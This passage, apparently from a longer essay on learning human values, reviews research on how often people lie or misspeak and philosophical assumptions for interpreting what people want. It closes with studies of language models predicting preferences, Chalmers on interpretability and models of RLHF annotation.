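The researchers knew that the thumbs up for Blink-182 was misleading because the participant told them. An observer can't count on such confessions. But if psychologists had measured how often people lie and misspeak, he might be able to treat each new speaker as a random member of the population and start from the average person's speaking rule. In Ana's case, he could base the prior f(r) on those measurements.

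To measure how often people say false things, researchers need a record of the truth to compare with the statements. They have found ways to get one for some kinds of statement.

### A die that nobody else sees

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, measured lying in a group without identifying individual liars. They asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the number. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. Anyone could safely claim 5 francs, but if everyone was honest, each payoff should make up about a sixth of the reports.

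The second column of the table shows what 389 first-time participants reported. The other two columns show the reports expected if everyone truthfully reported the first roll, as instructed, or if everyone reported the better of two rolls.

| Payoff in francs | Actual reports | First roll | Better of two rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 16.7% | 13.9% |
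| 3 | 12.6% | 16.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 16.7% | 30.6% |

If the rolls came out evenly, at least 29 per cent of participants misreported, because reports of the top two payoffs exceeded their expected share by that much. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi assume that nobody falsely claimed to have won nothing, so the 6.4 per cent who reported a zero were all honest. Honest people should roll each of the six numbers equally often, so an estimated 39 per cent of participants, about six times that share, were honest. By similar reasoning, at most 22 per cent would have claimed 5 francs whatever they rolled. Others apparently lied but claimed only 4, perhaps because a 4 looks less suspicious.

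The group's results also let us estimate how likely an individual was to be lying. About 136 people claimed 5 francs, but only about 65 should have rolled a five, so a person who made this claim was slightly more likely than not to be lying.

These estimates assume that participants used number words normally and wanted money. The finding that some people misreported doesn't depend on the first assumption, because if participants had swapped the names of the numbers and reported honestly, each name would still have come up a sixth of the time. But suppose everyone had subtracted their true payoff from 5 and reported the result, claiming 0 after winning 5, 1 after winning 4, and so on. The reports would also have been even, and the researchers would have concluded that everyone was honest. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that people want money and so don't usually lie to make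 themselves poorer. Without any assumption about why people lie, the actual reports fit any proportion of liars from 29 to 100 per cent.

To partly test the assumption about money, the researchers let 34 other people choose a payoff from 0 to 5 francs without rolling the die. Twenty-nine took 5, but four took 4 and one took 1. Some of the restraint in the main experiment may therefore have been modesty.

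Another possible explanation is that some participants reported the wrong roll by mistake, since the instructions invited them to roll several times to check that the die was fair. If everyone had honestly reported the better of two rolls, the results would look fairly similar to the actual ones, though with fewer zeros, as the last column shows. Widespread confusion is unlikely, because every screen reminded participants that only the first roll counted. But some may have rerolled on purpose to give themselves an excuse.

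Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* describes an experiment in which Pascual-Ezama and colleagues distinguished several kinds of dishonesty by having people roll a die on a website and report the result. Some people reported a different number from the one they rolled, and others kept rolling until they got a number they liked. About 15 per cent made up a result without visiting the site, and only 40 per cent were fully honest. Someone who saw only the reports could not have told these groups apart.

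### How far the results generalise

The Zurich students were less honest than the average group in studies of this kind. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants, and concluded that "people lie surprisingly little". They scored each group on a scale where 0 means it earned what honest people would earn and 1 means everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.23. The Zurich students averaged 3.52 francs, against 2.50 for honest reporting and 5 for the maximum claim, which gives a score of 0.41.

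A group would score 0.23 if 23 per cent of its members always claimed the maximum and the rest were honest, or if nearly everyone exaggerated a little. Experiments in which each person reports many times help to distinguish these cases. When people reported many coin tosses or similar draws with two outcomes, only 3.6 per cent claimed the better outcome every time.

Studies disagree about whether people lie more when they have more to gain. Abeler and colleagues found almost no effect. *The truth about lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, found that the size of the reward did matter. One possible reason is that its experiments also included games in which one player can send another a misleading message. Kajackaite and Gneezy report in *Incentives and cheating* that earlier research found higher stakes increased lying in those games but not in private die rolls.

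Honesty also varies with the setting. The meta-analysis of 565 experiments found more dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies. In Zurich, 111 people happened to take part twice, and the proportion claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52 per cent the first time to 77 per cent the second. An observer who applies a rate from one of these experiments to a speaker therefore has to decide which situation the speaker is in and whether she has been in it before.

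### Keeping count of one's own lies

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know the truth. The *Preferences for Truth-telling* website gives the example of a job applicant describing his skills. One alternative is to ask people how often they lie.

Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty per cent said none, and 5 per cent reported almost half of all the lies. Serota and Levine (2014) found a similar group of prolific liars in the United Kingdom, and *A Few Prolific Liars* lists a replication in Japan.

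In a longer project, 632 people reported 116,366 lies over 91 days, or about two per person per day. Lies made up 7 per cent of their communication, and almost nine in ten were little white lies. About three quarters of the participants consistently told few lies. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi cite older research by DePaulo and colleagues in which people lied in 20 to 31 per cent of their social interactions. The two figures need not conflict, because one interaction can contain dozens of statements.

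A few people tell so many of the lies that the average rate describes hardly anyone. Suppose that 100 people each make 100 statements, and that 95 of them lie once while the other five lie 19 times each. The five tell half of the lies. The average rate is 1.9 per cent, nearly twice the rate for most people and a tenth of the rate for the prolific liars. To use these results, an observer has to work out which kind of person is speaking.

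These studies rely on people to report their own lies honestly, which is an obvious weakness. A prolific liar may be among the 60 per cent who reported no lies. Even sincere participants may forget, or may not count "I'd love to come" as a lie. Serota and Levine defend self-reports by citing research in which people who reported more lies also lied more on other measures. This is good evidence that the reports help to rank people by honesty, but it doesn't show how often they lie. If everyone reported exactly half of their lies, for example, the studies would still rank people correctly but would miss half of the lies.

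### Slips of the tongue

*Language Production and Perception*, a University of Pennsylvania course page, gives rates of about one slip per thousand words and, typically, about three words a second. At those rates, a speaker should make a slip roughly every five or six minutes of continuous speech.

This rate suggests that the observer should rarely dismiss an inconvenient remark as a slip. "I'd like a decaf, please" has five words, so the chance that it contains any slip is only about one in 200. Most slips, such as "par cark" for "car park", would not turn one sensible order into another.

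Slips are unintended by definition, as Bencini's *Speech Errors in Language Production* (2025) makes clear, so a researcher who counts them needs to know what the speaker intended. Sometimes the speaker reveals this by correcting herself, as in "I really like to - hate to get up in the morning", an example from *Speech errors*. Without the correction, a researcher would probably have recorded that she liked getting up in the morning.

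In *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation*, Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues list slips from transcripts of recorded English conversations as a basis for estimating how common slips are. The list can include only slips that someone recognised. Nonsense words are easy to find, but a slip that produces a plausible, false statement about what someone wants may go unnoticed. Such slips could therefore be more common than these counts suggest, though this is not evidence that they are common enough to make most requests unreliable.

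### Catching other people's lies

People without special training or equipment do not reliably recognise lies, so their judgements cannot take the place of a record of the truth. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), by Bond and DePaulo, combined research from 206 documents, covering 24,483 such judges. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They correctly identified 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths.

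Researchers also could not rely on a few gifted judges to detect lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best individual scores, about 75 per cent, were no higher than luck would produce among so many people guessing, and that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

These experiments typically use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) revisits Bond and DePaulo's results with this feature in mind. To see why it matters, suppose that listeners judge 1,000 ordinary statements as accurately as the judges did, and that 7 per cent of them are lies, as in the 91-day project:

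| | Listeners call it a lie | Listeners call it true |
|---|---|---|
| 70 lies | 33 | 37 |
| 930 true statements | 363 | 567 |

Of the 396 statements that listeners call lies, only 33, or about 8 per cent, are lies, compared with about 6 per cent of those they accept and 7 per cent of all 1,000 statements. Their verdicts therefore barely help to identify lies. Listeners judge 600 statements correctly, whereas someone who believed everything would judge 930 correctly.

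*Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011) tests whether people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give too few. It found a correlation of 0.59 between judgements that someone was lying and impressions of incompetence, so listeners may well disbelieve an honest person who fumbles for words. Armstrong may still be right that some people grimace when they claim values they lack, but ordinary listeners' impressions would be a weak way to detect this.

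To score how well judges detect lies, researchers have to know which statements are lies, and they can often arrange this by telling some speakers to lie. This works well when a speaker says she took an envelope and a camera shows she didn't. But if researchers told her to pretend to like a painting, they would first have to find out whether she liked it, probably by asking her.

### What people say they would pay

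Economists have a measure that seems closer to values. They compare what people say they would pay for something with what people pay when the money is real. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 28 studies that used the same method for hypothetical and real payments. Among 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, although a few ratios were much higher. Murphy, Allen and colleagues note that people are widely believed to overstate by more than this, by a factor of two or three.

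At that ratio, someone who says she would pay $13.50 to protect a wood actually pays $10. Her answer overstates her payment, but that leaves open how much she values the wood.

| What the wood is worth to her | What she says | What she pays | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 13.50 | 10 | She exaggerates in the survey |
| 13.50 dollars | 13.50 | 10 | She answers honestly, then pays less because others will protect the wood anyway |
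| 20 dollars | 13.50 | 10 | She understates its value in the survey, and by more when she has to pay |

Every row gives the same ratio. Economists usually choose the first row by definition. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt's meta-analysis of 77 studies, defines the accuracy of a survey method by how closely its answers match what people are really willing to pay. Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed the same gap as "criterion validity", with actual payment as the criterion.

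Measuring error by the ratio of hypothetical to real payments is sensible for a shopkeeper who wants to know what customers will pay. Using it to learn values requires assuming that payments reveal what people care about, which is the assumption about the planner that the theorem on behaviour challenged. If anchoring on a social security number raised both hypothetical and real payments by a fifth, the ratio would stay the same and the measure would show no additional error.

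### Facts, minds and values

Some experiments can measure honesty about people's thoughts, as well as about dice and envelopes. Participants privately predict the outcome of a coin toss, see the result, and earn money if they say they predicted correctly. Nobody else can know what a participant predicted, but about half of all predictions should be right by chance. If 70 per cent of a large group claim success, some of them are lying about what they had in mind.

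Abeler and colleagues found that people claimed somewhat more in experiments where they reported a thought than in those where they reported a die roll. Kajackaite and Gneezy compared the two kinds of report directly and found the same thing. People may therefore be less honest about their thoughts than about a die, even when nobody can check either report.

Researchers can measure lying about coin-toss predictions because they know how many predictions should succeed by chance, but they have no such benchmark for how many people prefer tea. If 70 per cent of a town say they prefer tea, the true figure could be 70 per cent, or 50 per cent with two in five coffee drinkers lying.

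Randomised response, a technique Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, can partly correct for lying in surveys. Suppose that 5 per cent of parents say yes when a researcher asks whether they regret having children. The researcher then asks 1,000 similar parents to toss a coin in private. Those who get heads must say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails must answer truthfully. A yes no longer shows that a parent has regrets, so parents have less reason to lie. If 560 say yes, about 500 of them got heads. The other 60 come from the 500 or so who got tails, which suggests that 12 per cent of parents have regrets. More than half of those parents would then have hidden their regret when asked directly.

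This measures the rate of lying about values only if parents follow the instructions and tell the truth once the coin protects them. If 20 of the parents who got heads couldn't bring themselves to say yes, then 80 of the yeses came from tails, and the true figure is 16 per cent. A parent who won't admit the regret even to herself will say no under either method. The technique shows that people answer differently when they feel safer, and it is reasonable to trust the safer answers more, but there is no separate record of regret to show how far to trust them.

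An observer who applies the rates for factual statements to statements about values assumes that people are about equally honest about both. The 91-day project gives some reason to doubt this. If almost nine in ten lies are white lies, many of them probably concern what the speaker likes, such as a scarf or somebody's cooking. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 statements are lies, and that 100 of the 1,000 are about likes and wants, including 30 of the lies. Then 30 per cent of statements about likes and wants are lies, compared with about 4 per cent of the rest. An observer who applied the overall rate of 7 per cent to every statement would be far too trusting of statements about likes and wants and too suspicious of the rest.

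## Assumptions that rule readings out, and what each costs

Nobody has measured how honestly people report their wants, so an observer who hears Ana ask for tea has to assume something about her that he can't check. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have proposed assumptions he could use. Each rules out some readings in which Ana wants coffee, and each leads to mistakes about some people.

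### Charity and the choice of a scale

Davidson's principle of charity rules out readings that make a speaker wrong most of the time. If Ana says "It's raining" whenever it rains, the interpreter rejects the reading on which her words mean that it is dry, because it would make her wrong every time. Davidson considered the principle necessary for understanding a speaker at all, rather than a form of generosity.

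Charity about beliefs doesn't rule out the inverted reading, in which Ana knows she wants coffee and says the opposite. Davidson's interpreter avoids the problem by starting from the sentences a speaker *holds true*. An observer who has only heard Ana talk doesn't know which sentences those are unless he assumes she means what she says.

Davidson accepted that several interpretations might suit a speaker equally well, but thought this harmless. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that he compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. They add that other philosophers have doubted whether the differences his theory allows are as superficial as that.

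The comparison with temperature scales suits differences that keep the ranking the same, such as scoring Ana's tea and coffee at 20 and 10 instead of 2 and 1. It doesn't suit the inverted reading, which makes Ana's favourite drink the one she likes less, because changing from Centigrade to Fahrenheit never changes which of two kettles is hotter.

The temperature scale that Anders Celsius proposed in 1742 also ran backwards, with water boiling at 0 and freezing at 100. People who knew this could use it without trouble, but anyone who mistook it for the modern scale would have taken ice for boiling water. Similarly, a helper who tries to raise Ana's score but has its sign wrong will take her worst outcome for her best.

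Charity also deals awkwardly with reasonable mistakes. Suppose a man says that the last train leaves at midnight, but the railway changed the timetable yesterday. An interpreter who assumes he is right would have to reinterpret "midnight" or "train". The philosopher Richard Grandy avoided this problem in 1973 with a principle of *humanity*, under which interpreters attribute to a speaker roughly the beliefs and desires they would have in the speaker's circumstances. Anyone who had read only the old timetable would make the same mistake, so the man probably has a false belief.

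The principle of humanity counts against the inverted reading, since few interpreters can imagine asking every morning for a drink they don't want, for no reason. But it makes the interpreter's own wants the standard. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson repeat earlier critics' point that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would each interpret the same woman differently, however charitable they were. If she says she would rather spend Christmas alone, a sociable friend may think she is putting on a brave face and visit her anyway.

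### Lewis's two kinds of principle

Lewis developed a more detailed version over two decades, combining principles of *fit* with principles of humanity. Elliott (2023) sets it out in *Radical Misinterpretation* and defends it against critics who, he thinks, have mostly attacked a different view.

The principles of fit connect beliefs and desires to evidence and behaviour. In Lewis's deliberately oversimplified model, a person has a probability distribution P over the ways the world might be, and a function U that scores how good each of them is. After receiving evidence e, she values an action a at

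Σ P(w | e and a) · U(w), with the sum taken over all possible worlds w.

P and U fit her if, whatever evidence she received, she would take an action that scores at least as high as any other open to her. This includes evidence she never actually receives. In Elliott's example, a man fears clowns because he would run from a red nose and silly shoes, even though the circus never comes to town.

Lewis expected many assignments of beliefs and desires to fit equally well, and used the principle of humanity to choose among them. He presumed that people's basic desires have limits, so that craving a saucer of mud for no further reason would be unintelligible. He also presumed limits on what people find plausible before they have any evidence, and on how contrived their beliefs and desires can be. This rules out, for example, a basic desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and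 in that case to live for an even number of weeks.

We can apply both kinds of principle to a woman who asks for tea and drinks it.

| Hypothesis | Does it fit? | Does humanity count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| She wants coffee and always does what she expects to be worst | No | It doesn't need to |
| She wants nothing at all | Yes, because every action ties for best | Yes, because people want things |
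| She wants to do precisely whatever she in fact does | Yes | Yes, because the desire is too contrived |
| She prefers coffee but wants to please the aunt who sends her tea | Yes | No |

Lewis's principles exclude the first three rows, which are the degenerate explanations of behaviour. The last row is an ordinary lie with an ordinary motive, and the principles should not exclude it, because some people do drink tea to please an aunt. Lewis's interpreter would know what the tea drinker would order if her aunt were away, but a real observer usually doesn't.

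Several of the critics whom Elliott answers took Lewis to mean that we should interpret people as being as rational as possible. Elliott shows that Lewis required only near-enough rationality, because ordinary people know that they make mistakes. This is more realistic, but it gives a value learner too little help in telling mistakes from preferences, where help is most needed. A man who sets his alarm for six and sleeps until eight is near enough to rational whether or not he wants to get up. Lewis never worked out his principles in full, and he called what he offered a recipe for analyses.

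The presumptions can also be wrong about a particular person. Some people crave earth or clay, a condition called pica. An interpreter who follows Lewis will look for a further reason, such as the taste or a mineral deficiency, and will often be right to do so. Strong enough evidence can override Lewis's presumptions, but someone with unusual wants has to supply more of it than other people do.

### Whether preferences would be enough

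Decision theorists have proved *representation theorems* that seem to let an interpreter calculate a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences, without the principle of humanity. The theorems show that if the preferences meet certain conditions, there are probabilities and values that would produce exactly those preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson concentrate on one that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, because both Davidson and Lewis admired it.

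One objection is that preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix only the product of probability and value. In an invented example, Karla will be promoted, sacked or left where she is, and we know which news she would rather hear.

| | Promoted | Sacked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading: her estimate of the chance | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| First reading: value to her | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Second reading: her estimate of the chance | 40% | 20% | 40% |
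| Second reading: value to her | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Chance times value, on either reading | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

She ranks every piece of news, including partial news, the same way on both readings. Learning only that she won't be sacked is worth 0.67 to her on the first reading and 0.5 on the second. It is better than no news and worse than a promotion on both.

On the first reading, Karla is a pessimist who longs for promotion, and on the second, she is an optimist who dreads being fired. A friend who could either cut her risk of being fired or raise her chance of promotion by ten percentage points would need to know which reading is right. He might not learn this by watching her choose between a training course and a good employment lawyer, because the readings can also differ on how much she expects each to help.

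The friend could offer her £10 if she is promoted or £10 if she is sacked, and see which she takes. But she has to understand the offer, so he must already share a language with her. He must also assume that £10 would be worth the same to her whether or not she had a job. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find the same pattern throughout the existing theorems. Some leave beliefs undetermined, while others determine them by imposing conditions that no actual person meets, or by using preferences that an interpreter couldn't discover from physical facts.

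Their interpreter starts with only the physical facts, so a method that needs a shared language won't work for it. That need is a less serious problem for someone who can ask Karla questions in English and is only unsure whether to believe her.

Elliott replies that Lewis used evidence as well as preferences to derive beliefs and desires. If Karla's manager has praised her for years, the second reading is more plausible, because people who hear a lot of praise usually expect promotion. Elliott argues that the theorems support the opposite of the usual conclusion, since they yield a unique answer only under unrealistic conditions.

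He also denies that we can read preferences off choices. His example is a cyclist who sees another coming towards him in his lane. The cyclist would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other go round him, and least of all to stop. To find out whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we might block the other lane, removing his first option. But blocking it also makes him believe that the other cyclist can't go round him, so he stops.

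Elliott seems to be right about Lewis. In defending Lewis, he also concedes that choices don't determine desires without assumptions about what people are like, which is the point that matters for value learning. Lewis conjectured that only one interpretation could satisfy all his principles perfectly, but he gave no proof, and said that if he was wrong, some principle must still be missing.

### Sentences nobody utters

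Some bad readings give Ana's words the wrong meanings, and an interpreter can try to exclude them by preferring natural meanings. Lewis came to rely on this preference because of a problem about sentences nobody utters.

David Lewis said that a population uses English if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in English. But almost every English sentence goes unused, if only because most are too long, and nobody can lie with a sentence that nobody utters. English speakers are therefore equally truthful in another language that matches English on every sentence they use but gives the unused ones quite different meanings. Stephen Schiffer raised this problem, and Lewis answered that listeners still trust an unused sentence in a minimal way, because they think somebody would be slightly more likely to utter it if it were true. John Hawthorne objected that the probability of hearing such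 a sentence is exactly zero.

In *Meaning Without Use*, Lewis (1992) rejected Hawthorne's objection but still gave up his own answer. He argued that the probability of hearing a given very long sentence isn't zero, because people would rather bet on hearing a particular thousand-word sentence than a million-word one. But anyone who did hear an enormous, tangled sentence would assume the speaker was filibustering, raving or trying to win a bet, so whether it was true would make almost no difference to the chance of hearing it.

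Lewis's new answer was extrapolation. Use fixes the meanings of the sentences people utter, those meanings fix the rules of the language, and the rules fix the meanings of the sentences nobody utters. But many sets of rules fit the sentences in use. One is ordinary English grammar plus a clause stating that any expression with more than forty occurrences of "cabbage" means that God is great. Lewis called such grammars "bent" and replied that we have no trouble telling them from straight ones.

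Lewis thought this assumption was worth making, even though it requires us to take the difference between straight and bent rules for granted. We can't explain the difference by saying that straight rules are the ones we can state briefly in English, because it was supposed to help settle what English sentences mean.

A preference for straight rules excludes readings with arbitrary exceptions, such as one on which "tea" means coffee in any sentence spoken on a leap day. It also gives a meaning to "The number of trees in Canada is odd", a sentence that people can't use to inform one another. It doesn't exclude the inverted reading, which changes no meanings.

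Lewis also hoped that all straight grammars that agree about the sentences in use would agree about the others, though he admitted he had no guarantee. This hope is reasonable for grammar but less reasonable for the words people use about values. A grandmother who says she wants her grandchildren to have a long and healthy life has never had to decide whether that includes living to 300 in a body that doctors have mostly replaced. We could extend "healthy life" to that case in more than one straightforward way.

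### At most one lie

An observer could instead assume a limit on how many of Ana's answers are false, without assuming anything about why. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam posed a puzzle in which someone thinks of a whole number from one to a million, and you have to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. If all her answers are true, 20 questions suffice, because each can halve the possibilities and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Ulam asked how many you need if she may lie once.

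You need only 25 questions, whereas asking each of the 20 questions twice, and repeating one a third time if the answers differ, can take up to 41. A counting argument shows why fewer than 25 won't do. If you ask q questions, each number can produce q + 1 different records of answers: one with no lies, and one for each place where the lie might come. No two numbers can share a record, so a million times q + 1 can't exceed the number of possible records, 2^q, and this requires q to be at least 25.

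| Questions | Records needed | Records available |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25,000,000 | 16,777,216 |
| 25 | 26,000,000 | 33,554,432 |

This shows only that 24 questions are too few. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 are sufficient.

Asking only five extra questions protects against a lie, a slip or a false belief, even if you don't know which answer was false or what caused it. For a single preference, if Ana answers the same question n times and at most k of her answers are false, the majority answer is right whenever n is greater than 2k.

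The method works only if the limit on her lies is correct, and her answers may not reveal that it isn't. Suppose the number is between 0 and 15, and you ask in turn whether each of its four binary digits is a 1. Someone thinking of 5, which is 0101 in binary, should answer no, yes, no, yes. If she lies every time, she answers yes, no, yes, no. An honest person thinking of 10, which is 1010, would give the same answers, and repeating the questions wouldn't tell the two apart. A liar who broke the limit carelessly would probably contradict herself, but one who lied consistently wouldn't.

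Measured error rates don't provide the limit either, because they are averages, and a few people lie far more often than most. Also, unlike a number, what a person wants may change partway through the questions.

### Three friends

The observer could ask other people about Ana. Suppose her friends Eva, Finn and Gita each answer hundreds of yes-or-no questions about what she likes. Eva is right 90 per cent of the time, Finn 80 and Gita 70, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and their mistakes are independent. The observer knows none of this and sees only how often they agree.

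Eva and Finn agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The probability of agreement is 0.66 for Eva and Gita, and 0.62 for Finn and Gita.

To work backwards, let a friend's *edge* be twice her accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives an edge of 0. For any two friends, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their edges:

- Eva × Finn = 0.48
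- Eva × Gita = 0.32
- Finn × Gita = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Eva's edge, which is 0.64. Her edge is therefore 0.8 or −0.8, and either value determines the other two edges.

| Friend | Accuracy on the first solution | Accuracy on the second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Finn | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gita | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With only two friends, the observer would have a single product and couldn't recover either friend's accuracy from it. With three, he can recover each person's accuracy without checking any answers, except that he can't tell which of the table's two columns is correct. The second solution reverses every fact about Ana, so under it, if all three friends say she likes opera, she probably doesn't. The observer can rule out that solution by assuming that one friend, no matter which, is right more than half the time. The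 other two must then be as well, because they agree with that friend more than half the time.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail here, because Ana's friends know what she likes mainly from what she told them. Suppose they share a set of beliefs about her that is right 80 per cent of the time, and that Eva, Finn and Gita report those beliefs correctly 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. They agree with each other as often as before, so the observer still calculates accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent, but their real accuracies are 74, 68 and 62 per cent.

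If Ana has been misleading everyone and the shared beliefs are right only 30 per cent of the time, Eva is right 34 per cent of the time, but the observer still calculates 90 per cent. Asking more friends wouldn't help if Ana told them the same things. Asking her dentist and her bank might help, because they have different reasons for knowing about her.

### What language models have absorbed

People rarely state the assumptions they use to judge what others want, but those assumptions shape much of what people write. A system trained on enough text might learn them.

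Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has worked on learning values from behaviour, questioned whether Armstrong's impossibility result matters much in practice. He pointed to a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and played so badly that he won.

Armstrong agreed that this would be ridiculous. But he had played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose to encourage her, and sometimes failed because she didn't see the trick he had left open. The moves alone don't show whether the player is a champion with $700,000 at stake or a father with 700,000 Monopoly dollars at stake. People tell the two apart by context, and a system has to get its understanding of context from something other than the moves.

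Armstrong then tried both stories on GPT-3, an early large language model. Its answer for the match against the computer was that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's daughter, the answer was that Kasparov's intentions were hard to know but that he probably cared more about encouraging her. Armstrong concluded that such models could supply the missing assumptions, provided their words stayed connected to the right things in the world and they extended concepts to new cases as people would. The test used a handful of prompts with no systematic comparison, and the right answers were obvious to anyone who knows how parents treat their children.

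Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues later ran a much more demanding test, reported in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026). They gave people and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans. The human results were unpublished when the researchers questioned the model, so it couldn't have had access to them.

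| Who made the two choices | How often the choices matched |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 61% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 74% |
| A person and GPT-5.4 answering immediately | About 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4 reasoning first | About 68% |

The model's choice thus predicted a stranger's choice better than another stranger's choice did, partly because the model's answers are steadier. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people chose as if at random about 30 per cent of the time and that, without this noise, an average of 80 per cent of them preferred the same life. They estimate that the model identified the majority's preference for 86 per cent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 per cent when it reasoned first, though both figures are very uncertain.

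The researchers also worked out how much income people would trade for other things. When the model answered immediately, its answers implied values for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work that were within 50 per cent of people's. When it reasoned first, the implied values differed from people's by 50 to 150 per cent, although its choices matched theirs slightly better.

This is good evidence that a language model contains detailed information about what people say they want, but inferring what they do want still requires assumptions. The estimate of 80 per cent assumes that people's inconsistency is random noise. The researchers also had to decide what counts as a bias. The order of the stories affected people's choices, and it affected the model's immediate choices about five times as strongly in the opposite direction. Everyone will agree that coming first on the page doesn't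 make a life better, but this agreement, like the agreement about anchoring, doesn't come from the data.

If people chose the lives they thought they ought to prefer, a model that matched them would make the same choices. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain whether such models recover preferences or reproduce biases that look like preferences.

The model also seems to be more accurate about the typical American than about any particular one. Giving it each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children did not help much, and neither did adding the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like risk, work and money. An observer who used such a model to interpret Ana would get a reasonable guess about what someone who says such things usually wants. That guess would be least reliable if Ana were unusual, and her words might have been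 the only evidence that she was.

### Evidence from inside the head

Ana's brain might show what she wants whether or not she says so. Armstrong's own programme for learning values starts from *partial preferences*, his term for comparisons a person makes within her mental model of the world, usually between two imagined situations that differ in only a few ways. For example, Ana pictures the morning with tea and the morning with coffee, and one seems better.

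If we could observe these comparisons, we could exclude many readings. Nobody's mental model contains a wish to do whatever they do, so nothing in it would match the greedy explanation. A woman who prefers coffee but praises tea should show a difference between what she imagines with pleasure and what she says. But partial preferences conflict. Ana may like coffee when she imagines drinking it and dislike it when she imagines lying awake afterwards. Someone has to decide how to combine the two preferences, and her brain may not contain an answer.

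To read Ana's preferences from her brain, we must know which of its states are preferences and what they are about. The philosopher David Chalmers separates these problems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which concerns explaining AI systems in terms of beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. Knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when we know the whole proposition, it may be a goal, a belief or something the system is supposing for the sake of argument. Similarly, a pattern of activity in Ana's brain that represents tea in the morning might be part of a wish, a prediction or a fear.

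Computer scientists can record every calculation an artificial system makes, which nobody can do with Ana. Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes, as a long-term goal. Even with a complete record of the calculations, we would still have to interpret it to work out the system's attitudes.

Lewis's theory suggests labelling the states by what each typically does in members of a species, and not only in the individual. If a state leads most people to seek out whatever they are thinking about, it is a good candidate for wanting. If Ana is in that state when she thinks of coffee, she then counts as wanting coffee, even if she has never ordered one. This method would expose a lone liar, but it depends on assuming that most people go after what they want and that Ana's brain is organised like theirs.

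### Taking people's word as a decision

All these assumptions treat Ana's words as evidence of something else, but a waiter usually treats her order as a reason to act in itself, because the choice is hers. If she orders tea, he brings tea, even if he suspects she likes coffee better.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) applies a similar distinction to the people whose judgements shape chatbots. Their judgements may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may be *evidence* about a fact, such as whether an answer is true or whether the public would find it offensive. Or the people may have some *authority* to decide how the system behaves.

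The difference shows when people disagree. Suppose seven of ten say a chatbot should not tell a certain joke, and three say it may.

| What their answers are | What the three dissenters show | What the designers should do |
|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgement | Probably that three people misjudged what the designers would say | Overrule anyone they disagree with |
| Evidence of public opinion | That about 30 per cent of the public may not mind | Record the split, then decide |
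| An exercise of authority | That three people lost a vote | Perhaps follow the majority, if that is a fair way to decide |

Only the second row requires the designers to work out whether people reported their opinions honestly. In the third row, a vote counts even if the voter privately finds the joke funny. Treating statements as authority makes the choice between readings of the speaker's values less important, but doesn't rule any of them out.

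Coyne thinks it implausible, however, that a lone annotator has any authority. He suggests that a group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. The wording of the question also matters, because annotators give evidence when asked "Do you think most people would find this offensive?" but are invited to decide when asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" He recommends that designers split the task into parts and choose the most suitable model for each.

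The waiter still has to know what "tea" means and whether Ana intended to say it. Ben was entitled to order decaf, but a waiter who had heard about the long drive ahead should check before pouring it. People with the power to decide also have a reason to use it tactically, as Carl did with the thermostat, unless the rule for combining their votes is strategyproof.

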